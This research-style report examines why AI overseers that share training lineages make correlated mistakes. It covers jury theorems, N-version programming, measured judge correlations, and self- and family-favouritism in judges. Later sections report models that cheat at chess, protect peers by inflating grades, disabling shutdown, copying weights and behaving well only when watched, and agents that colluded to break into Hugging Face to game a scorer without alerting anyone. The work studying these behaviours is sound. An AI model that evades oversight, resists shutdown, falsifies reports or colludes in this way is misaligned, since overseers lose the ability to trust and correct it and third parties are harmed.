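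Zhao and Zhong studied only teachers and students with the same base, and trained every student with LoRA, so their results don't show whether the pattern holds between different models. If harmful traits behave as colours do, two related models could have similar but not identical faults. A test designed to find one model's known fault would then miss the other's.

Dubiński and colleagues show that a teacher model can pass on more than simple preferences to a student. One of their teachers answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on numbers generated by that teacher answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with male names or no names. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could not win honestly. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for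 students of teachers without the trait.

The chess result is the most relevant to oversight, because Anthropic asks some of its overseers to look for cheating on tasks. A student with this tendency might also judge such cheating acceptable when it reviews another model's work. However, Dubiński and colleagues measured how the student played and did not ask it to judge another model's play.

### The same raters, rewards and rules

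After pre-training, a developer may train several models on the same examples and rewards. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* suggests that the examples matter for safety. Researchers gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, on Gemini's own mixture of examples. The resulting models performed remarkably like the finished products on tests that included cheating, unsafe answers and needless refusals. A harmful pattern in that mixture could therefore affect both models, even though they start from different weights. The team warns that other model families may not work this way.

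Rewards can spread a fault too. According to *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward meant for good answers in a "Nerdy" style had accidentally favoured mentioning them. That style accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other styles. OpenAI noticed the habit because goblins are conspicuous. If the reward had favoured a plausible but mistaken way of checking code, users would have found the error much harder to spot.

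In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict people's ratings of answers and supplies the reward. Dung and Mai point out that this assumes raters can recognise good work. If raters give high marks to confident answers they cannot check, a model trained on the ratings learns to sound confident, and an overseer trained on them may learn to treat confidence as a sign of quality.

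Some developers train models using feedback from an AI model that applies a written constitution, a set of rules for how a model should behave. People can read and criticise these rules. But if the rules omit some kind of harm, both the model that learns from them and the overseer that applies them may miss it. The two models can also start from the same weights, in which case they share any faults in those weights as well. Both risks are inferred from how the training works.

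### Alignment techniques that fail together

Dung and Mai ask whether different techniques for making AI safe would fail under the same conditions. If ten safeguards each independently fail one time in ten, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail one time in ten, so using ten is no better than using one.

Their list of seven techniques includes human feedback, AI feedback and debate. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will surpass it. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue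 goals.

| Condition | Techniques it could undermine | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
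| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Lessons from training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | – |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, the three techniques that developers can most easily add to their present methods, share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate could expose a model that pretends to behave well, which representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering makes up for most of debate's weaknesses. Nobody yet knows whether the two would work together in a leading model,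 and both depend on good behaviour carrying over safely from training.

Dung and Mai reasoned about how the techniques should behave but ran no experiments, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some entries in their table are debatable. For example, it lists iterated amplification as prone to neither deception nor collusion, while their text says it may be prone to both. The overlap among the three cheap techniques is more convincing, because all three adjust a pre-trained model using judgements of its answers.

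If a developer trains both its working models and their overseers with human and AI feedback, the five conditions in the table threaten both techniques and both sets of models. Adding another overseer trained the same way adds another review of the work but removes none of these conditions.

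## How much does a second overseer add when its errors are shared?

A second overseer helps only with the bad actions the first one misses. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, the second should catch those actions as often as it catches any others, and the failure rates multiply. When each overseer misses one bad action in ten, both miss one in a hundred, and a third of the same quality reduces that to one in a thousand. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) compares the idea to sending three engineers to check a bridge. Dung and Mai multiply failure rates in the same way for their ten independent safeguards. Safeguards that always fail together are the opposite extreme, and most real overseers probably fall in between.

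### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for relying on many fallible judges is the jury theorem that the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that jurors decide by majority vote, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that they err independently. Under these assumptions, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a jury of three is right about 78% of the time and a jury of nine about 90%. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes such results as the technical core of the case for democracy based on the quality of its decisions.

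Independence is the harder condition to meet. *Independence Revisited*, a book chapter on the theorem, shows that a lack of direct interaction between voters is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Dietrich and List explain in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's model requires the defendant's guilt or innocence to be the latest common cause of all the votes. But the jurors have also seen the same evidence, which is a later common cause. If a forged letter would convince most people who read it, adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more likely. For AI overseers, a shared training lineage is another such common cause.

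### Two formulas

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two overseers will accept the same false claim. Applied to bad actions, their formula gives the rate of shared misses:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The share of bad actions that both overseers miss is p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each misses and r is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the rate for independent overseers, and the second is what the correlation adds. If each overseer misses 10%, the square root is 0.09. The share that both miss is then 1% when r is 0, 4.6% when r is 0.4, and 10% when r is 1, where the second overseer catches nothing that the first misses.

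If two overseers differ in quality, the share of cases they both miss can't exceed the share the better one misses alone. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of miss rates of 10% and 5%. Overseers with these rates would both miss 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent, and at worst 5%, ten times as many. They reach that maximum when r is only about 0.69, because the worse overseer then misses every case the better one misses.

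The formula also shows that a related overseer can be a better second check than an unrelated one if it is accurate enough. Suppose the first overseer misses 10% of bad actions. Adding a related overseer that misses 5%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, leaves about 2.5% of bad actions undetected. Adding an unrelated one that misses 30% leaves 3%.

For a larger panel, the usual measure is the effective number of overseers:

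effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In this formula, k is the number of overseers on the panel and r is the average error correlation between pairs of them. The formula comes from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from ten members of one family than from ten strangers. If r is 0, the effective number is k, and if r is 1, it is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5, no number of overseers is worth more than two independent ones (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*). Repeated answers from a single model can be even more correlated. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.80 between them, which makes nine answers worth about 1.2 independent ones.

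The effective number describes how much averaging reduces the panel's error. It does not give the probability that every overseer misses the same action, which matters more when any one overseer could have stopped that action.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers tested whether separately written programs would fail independently long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several programmers write separate programs from the same specification, and a voting mechanism compares the results. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the control system disconnected. Swedish railways used two programs for signalling and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed.

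In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. All 27 programs processed simulated radar echoes to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million more.

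Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst passed 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong with a computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared at both universities, so shared teaching is an unlikely explanation. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

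Programs that share a fault can still fail on different cases. The mistake about cosines made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one failed on the same test only eight times. The mistake about straight lines made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 tests that the second failed. Two AI overseers with the same gap in their knowledge could follow either pattern.

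Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. They had cautiously concluded that the result might not extend to other programs, and that several versions could still be more reliable than one, though less so than if they failed independently.

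*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) attributes renewed interest in the method to language models, which have made programs much cheaper to write. If one model writes all the versions, they come from far more similar sources than versions written by students at two universities.

### When half the misses have a common cause

Reliability engineers model shared failures with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also affects all similar components. Such a cause can defeat any number of backups. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration disabled all three parts of a triple-redundant system. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor model to AI auditors.

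Take three overseers that each miss 10% of bad actions, where any one of them can stop an action. A bad action gets through only if all three miss it. If they are independent, this happens 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each overseer's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of attack that none of them learned to recognise. These attacks make up 5% of bad actions, and all three overseers miss them. For each overseer to miss 10% overall, it must also miss about 5.3% of the remaining bad actions, and it misses those independently of the others. The rate at which all three miss is therefore

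0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050

or about 5.0%, which is fifty times the figure for independent overseers.

| Number of overseers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half the misses have a common cause | The same group plus one unrelated overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 5.0% | 0.5% |

A hundred overseers with the same training lineage do no better than three, because the other 97 also miss the unfamiliar attacks that the first three miss. Adding one unrelated overseer that also misses 10% of attacks catches nine-tenths of what the others let through, which cuts the miss rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. Polybius's twenty witnesses may have failed to keep a Greek official honest because they, too, shared a weakness.

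When a reviewer shares errors with the model it checks, it misses more of the faults that reach it than its overall miss rate suggests. Suppose a coding model checks its own work and misses 10% of the faults. A reviewer with the same miss rate then examines the code, and half of each model's misses come from a shared cause that makes both miss the same faults. Out of 1,000 faults, the coding model leaves 100 for the reviewer, which misses about 53 of them, even though it misses only 10% of faults in general. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a reviewer from the same model family would catch only 9.9% of the faults it receives if 90% of the misses had a shared cause. They assumed the 90% figure rather than measuring it.

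### The price of a single veto

When any overseer can stop an action, one mistaken objection is enough to stop a good one. If three independent overseers each wrongly object to 5% of good actions, the chance that none objects to a good action is 0.95³, or about 86%, so together they stop about 14% of good actions.

These extra false alarms can easily outweigh the benefit when bad actions are rare. If 10 of 10,000 actions are bad, two independent overseers with the miss and false-alarm rates above would stop about 970 good actions and let through 0.1 bad actions on average. Adding a third would stop about 450 more good actions and reduce the average number of bad actions let through to 0.01. That may be worthwhile if a bad action could destroy a hospital's records. For ordinary bugs, which someone can fix later, engineers would probably switch off the third overseer.

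Requiring two of the three overseers to object cuts false alarms to about 0.7% of good actions, but lets through 2.8% of bad actions instead of 0.1%. Related overseers may raise the same false alarms, so together they stop fewer good actions. If half of their false alarms have a common cause, a single-veto rule stops about 10% of good actions instead of 14%. A developer who judges a panel by how rarely it interrupts work could therefore prefer overseers that are too similar.

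### Nine judges, two votes

The worked example assumed how much the overseers had in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had 100 human annotations, and Kohli counted the most common answer as correct.

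The judges disagreed with that answer on 28% to 36% of the items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error patterns but voted independently, and their majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

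All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Had their errors been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

The finding held when Kohli changed the task and the instructions. The effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other datasets of this type and on a test in which the judges chose the better of two answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Removing a judge improved the majority's accuracy in six of nine cases. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another.

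Kohli estimates that ten human annotators had an effective number of 5.79 on the main dataset and between 4.0 and 4.8 on two others. The comparison with models favours the annotators, because the answer most of them gave was treated as correct. If most annotators shared a misunderstanding, a model that avoided it would be marked wrong. Kohli also simulated the annotators by drawing labels from the overall results rather than tracking individuals across items.

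It is harder to say how much of the judges' similarity comes from difficult items. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only 6.8% of the accuracy gap, or 13.5% with finer groups. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of judges was just 2.67. But models may find different items difficult than people do. The judges also overused the label "contradiction", which accounted for about half of their wrong answers on the items that all nine missed. They may simply have applied different boundaries between the labels than the annotators did.

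Ghanem and Al-Bander counted nine judges as two independent ones and used that to estimate a beta factor of about 0.46 for auditors that each miss 10% of faults. This is close to the half in the worked example. They warn that 0.46 is the largest value consistent with the correlation, and that auditors may behave differently from judges of sentences. For electronic systems of different designs, the expected range in the engineering standard IEC 61508 is 0.005 to 0.05.

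### Questions that every model gets wrong

The correlation between pairs of overseers cannot show how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three overseers each miss 10 of the same 100 bad actions, and every pair has 4 misses in common. If those 4 are the same for every pair, all three overseers miss them, and the panel lets through 4% of bad actions. If each pair shares a different 4, no action gets past all three, and the panel lets through none. The correlation and the effective number of overseers are the same in both cases.

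If every model gives a wrong answer, no method of voting or choosing among their answers can produce the right one. Chen therefore measured directly how often this happens, for as many as 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Task | Models | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 67 | 330 | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% |
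| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0% |
| Graduate science, free response | Not all of those in the multiple-choice test | 79 | 12.7% |

On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2.1% of questions. The real rate was about 2.5 times as high, but that estimate is based on only 17 problems, and its plausible range is 3.0% to 8.1%.

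The form of a test affects how often all the models fail together. When Chen removed the multiple-choice options from the 79 science questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. With options, a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it, and among dozens of models at least one usually does. Overseers that choose between "safe" and "unsafe" can also be right by luck. A panel with a few members that object at random would rarely fail completely, but nobody could rely on its objections.

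Some questions that every model answers incorrectly are themselves flawed. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that all 37 models in an earlier comparison had answered the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions incorrectly. On seven of the 160, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. Six of those seven had either an error in the answer key or more than one correct option. Bradley considers such flaws exceptional, but they are most likely to appear in the questions where models agree most.

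Adding models can also reduce accuracy. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On the harder set of questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were of similar quality, a varied group beat repeated answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

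### More capable models, more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. They also accounted for the probability each model gave to every option, so two models that picked different wrong answers did not count as alike.

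Goel and colleagues divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues call it worrying because people will depend more on AI overseers as models' mistakes become harder to find.

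Shared misses can fall even as overseers become more similar, because more capable overseers also make fewer mistakes. Suppose two overseers improve from missing 10% of bad actions to missing 5%, while their correlation doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. By the formula for two overseers, their shared misses fall slightly, from 3.7% to 3.1%, but the second overseer now catches only 38% of what the first one misses, down from 63%.

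The study found a correlation but did not establish its cause, and its models, which came from a public leaderboard, are now old. The trend may not have continued at the same rate, but Chen's results on much newer models show that complete failures had not disappeared by June 2026.

### An error that the scores cannot show

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, without outside information, a developer cannot detect the overseers' shared errors by watching how their scores vary. They treat each score as the answer's true quality plus the overseer's error. If three overseers all give an answer 8 out of 10, its quality may be 8 and the overseers accurate, or its quality may be 5 and every overseer 3 points too generous. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases.

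Disagreement between judges reveals only the part of their errors that differs, and averaging removes only that part. When judges share an error, "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration," as the Gradient Institute puts it, because the error stays in the average and causes no disagreement.

Selecting answers by score makes the problem worse. If a model writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, it will tend to pick answers that the judges overrate for the same reason. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on the expected overrating, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. Going from 2 answers to 32 multiplies that part of the limit by about 2.2. The growth is slow, but a model in training may produce millions of answers. In a small test on mathematics problems, a panel of five judges still chose correct answers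 slightly more often than single judges, by 2.8 percentage points.

To find a shared error, the developer needs an anchor, meaning a measure of quality from outside the panel, such as a test that runs the code, a calculation with a known answer or an expert's inspection. If the anchor rates a good answer too low, every judge will appear to have rated it too high, so the anchor's mistake will look like a shared error. Two anchors with unrelated errors can solve this in principle. But when Afrin and Shihab tried to put a guaranteed limit on the error in a real task, 80 pairs of answers were far too few to be informative, and they estimated that they would need about 100,000.

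A consistency check can expose some shared errors without an anchor. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Only one can be true, so if two models accept both, they must share an error. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. In tests on written answers, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It works worst on overseers trained to be consistent. It would also be hard to apply to an agent's action, which has no obvious opposite.

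### From test questions to dangerous actions

Kohli, Chen, and Goel and colleagues all measured answers to test questions. An overseer watching an agent can have advantages that the tested models lacked. It may see the agent's reasoning, run its code or look up what a command does, and a bad action may be easier to recognise than a hard question is to answer. Kohli warns that the correlation could be different in code review. Given these measurements, independence is a poor default assumption for AI overseers, but putting 0.391 into the formula can't be relied on to give the right answer for a monitor that blocks commands.

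Even overseers with nothing in common would make somewhat correlated errors, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose every overseer catches the same four-fifths of bad actions, and has an independent, even chance of catching each of the rest. Each overseer misses 10% overall, and two together miss 5%, almost the same as the 5.3% for two overseers when half their misses have a common cause. But here three overseers together miss only 2.5%, and ten miss about 0.02%, because each additional overseer has an even chance of catching a hard case that the others missed.

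Adding overseers therefore helps if the shared errors come from hard cases, but not if they come from a fault that the whole lineage cannot recognise. Ghanem and Al-Bander make a similar comparison for nine auditors that each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of about 0.44 between their misses. The share of faults that all nine miss is 4.64% if the correlation comes from a common cause, and 0.94% if faults only vary in difficulty. Results from pairs of auditors fit both models equally well, so telling the models apart requires testing at least three auditors together.

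Tests on random questions cannot measure the added danger from a model that is trying to evade its overseers. Such a model would have reason to look for actions that all of them miss, and might choose those actions far more often than they would come up by chance. If it can find them, even a shared miss rate of 0.1% offers little protection.

Testing for very rare failures is impractical. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rate is extremely low, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. The three overseers in the worked example have a much less demanding target, but to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of bad actions get past all three, a developer would still need to try about 3,000 realistic bad actions and find that each one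 is caught by at least one overseer.

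## Do AI overseers go easy on themselves, their relatives or their peers?

An overseer that catches thousands of bad actions in a prepared test may still let through one of its own. Someone else usually wrote the test examples, so the overseer has no tie to them, but it may be partial when it reviews its own work or a related model's. Researchers have looked for leniency towards the overseer's own work, related models and AI models in general.

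### The overseer's own work

Some coding tools have a model write a change and then ask it, in the same conversation, whether the change is safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the model's judgement. They showed ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same actions in different ways. Sometimes an action appeared in a fresh conversation as something the user had supplied. At other times it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, or the model produced it and rated it in a single answer.

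In one experiment, the models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which fixes worked. Given a random working fix and a random broken one, the overseer rated the working fix higher 99% of the time in a fresh conversation. This fell to 92% when the fixes were its own earlier turns, and to 89% when it wrote and rated them in the same answer. Ratings rose most for the broken fixes, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

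The effect was sometimes much larger. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure change when it appeared as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Models also sometimes became stricter, but this was five to ten times rarer. Letting the models reason more did not consistently help.

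Telling a model that it had written a change made little difference to its average ratings, which typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named that model, another model or nobody as the author. In the bug-fixing test, the bias also largely disappeared when Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's fix into the conversation as if the overseer had written it. A developer who tested the overseer on such examples would therefore measure 99% but get about 90% in practice.

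In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that stated authorship did affect ratings in a more subjective task. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another language model's averaged about 4.5, while actual authorship made no difference.

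The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A shift of 0.4 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. But all ten of Chae and colleagues' judges moved in the same direction. Perhaps the label had more influence because no test can establish which story elements are best, whereas a test can show whether a bug fix works.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings than those of other models. This preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues allowed for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that hardly varied their ratings. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections more than a point above the others, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly.

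A judge may also pick its own bad answer because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers an equally poor answer from a model of similar ability. If the rates are the same, the judge is unsure rather than biased toward itself. Chae and colleagues cite an estimate that such uncertainty accounts for almost 90% of observed self-preference.

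This objection is strong against studies that compare different answers, but it does not explain Khullar and colleagues' result, because they compared ratings of the same action. Their result is also the easiest to act on, because developers can avoid most of the bias by copying the action into a new conversation. A reviewer that uses the same underlying model as the coder, as OpenAI's does, can still judge the code as if someone else had written it if it receives the code in a new conversation.

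### Models it taught and models in its family

A fresh conversation does not help if the overseer favours its relatives' writing style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that favour models trained on answers from a model related to the judge. In their main experiment, GPT-4o wrote 30,000 training answers for one student model and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 30,000 for another. Both students started from the same small base model, Mistral 7B. Each teacher then judged the two students' answers against each other.

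For each student, the calculation is

(win rate with its own teacher as judge − win rate with the other teacher as judge) ÷ (sum of the two win rates)

and the preference leakage score is the average for the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges, the score is 20%. With impartial judges, or judges that share the same preferences, it is zero.

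Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The judge had taught the writer; same prompts used again | 19.3% |
| The judge had taught the writer; new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
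| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

In the two cases where the judge had taught the writer, it did so indirectly, by teaching a model whose answers then trained the writer. The advantage therefore survived a second round of training almost intact.

The scores suggest that judges favour closer relatives more, but all five come from one pairing of GPT and Gemini models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the judges from different series, were also older and weaker, which may have made their preferences less pronounced. Judges did not always favour the students they had taught. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the teachers, the average score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. The two teachers may have preferred the same kind of answer, and the score cannot detect a shared preference.

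The judges seemed to favour their own students without recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their students' answers, they did about as well as chance. But a small text classifier was right 82.4% of the time about which of the three teachers had trained a student. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the favouritism score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Favouritism was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

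*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested family preference without training any students. Judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from different families, but no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three gave them an average of 54.4%, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The gaps ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. Li and colleagues' score of 8.9% for models of the same series corresponds to a gap of about 9 points when a student's two win rates add up to 100%, so the two designs give similar results.

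Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, so that differences in answer quality would not distort their measure of bias. They explain that comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families would have made it look heavily biased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. The same method would have made the Yi judge look impartial, because the weakness of Yi's answers would have hidden its preference for them. The family preference remained after they took account of human judgements of quality.

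The order of the answers affected the judges more than family preference did. When Awuni and colleagues swapped two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. All the models in this study date from 2024, and newer judges may be more consistent. A seven-point tilt could easily decide a close contest, but neither study shows that it would make an overseer approve a clearly dangerous command.

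### Protecting a peer from shutdown

An overseer may have more reason to be lenient when its report has consequences for the other model. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, placed AI agents in a fictional company where doing their assigned work properly would lead to another agent's shutdown. They did not tell the agents to protect their peers. In some scenarios the agent graded its peer's work, which was bound to fail. In others it managed the files containing the peer's weights.

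All eight models sometimes protected a peer by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown, copying the peer's weights to another server, or behaving honestly only when they thought people were watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports some of the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly, which still interferes with the people in charge but lets them know about it. It called the task unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

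Knowing of a peer also affected how the models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in an average of 31% of trials when it knew of a peer, compared with 1% when it did not. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier tests tried to preserve themselves largely because the prompts stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Dawn Song, who led the work on peers, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

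Potter and colleagues varied how well the agent and its peer had worked together. According to *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication by other researchers, the company's records gave the pair a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, depending on the condition. Models protected trusted peers most, but also protected uncooperative ones. The rates for inflated grades are differences from a baseline, so they exclude some leniency that would have occurred anyway.

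None of these conditions compares a peer from the agent's own lineage with one from another lineage, so the experiments don't show whether an overseer would protect a copy of itself more than another company's model. But the eight models came from six developers, and to protect a peer, the agents needed to know only that it existed and how it had behaved. If overseers protect any AI model that faces shutdown, choosing an overseer from another developer will not solve the problem.

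The replication covered five of the models and found the same effect of trust in most scenarios, but the rates were less stable. They were within 10 percentage points of the originals for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 for Gemini 3 Flash. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash on their original set-up. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. A figure such as 99.7% is therefore evidence that the behaviour can be extreme, but a poor estimate of how often it would happen elsewhere.

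The replication's most informative experiment replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested did not protect the AI agent significantly more or less than the employee, which counts against the idea that AI models have a special loyalty to each other. The result is not entirely reassuring, because an overseer that falsifies reports out of kindness is still unreliable. But most overseers face a milder choice, since reporting a broken line of code doesn't normally get the coding model deleted.

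### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running them on cybersecurity tasks and had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

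Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. To get a passing score anyway, they were looking for information at Hugging Face about how the automatic scorer worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours joined in.

Some agents objected. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another stayed in the attack but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed it complied. But objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

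METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did. Some reasoned that it was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Others instead raised their concerns with the attackers on the message board. Their silence shows that the presence of many AI agents does not by itself provide oversight. But because nobody had asked these agents to watch one another, we cannot infer how often an agent with the job of reporting would have stayed silent.

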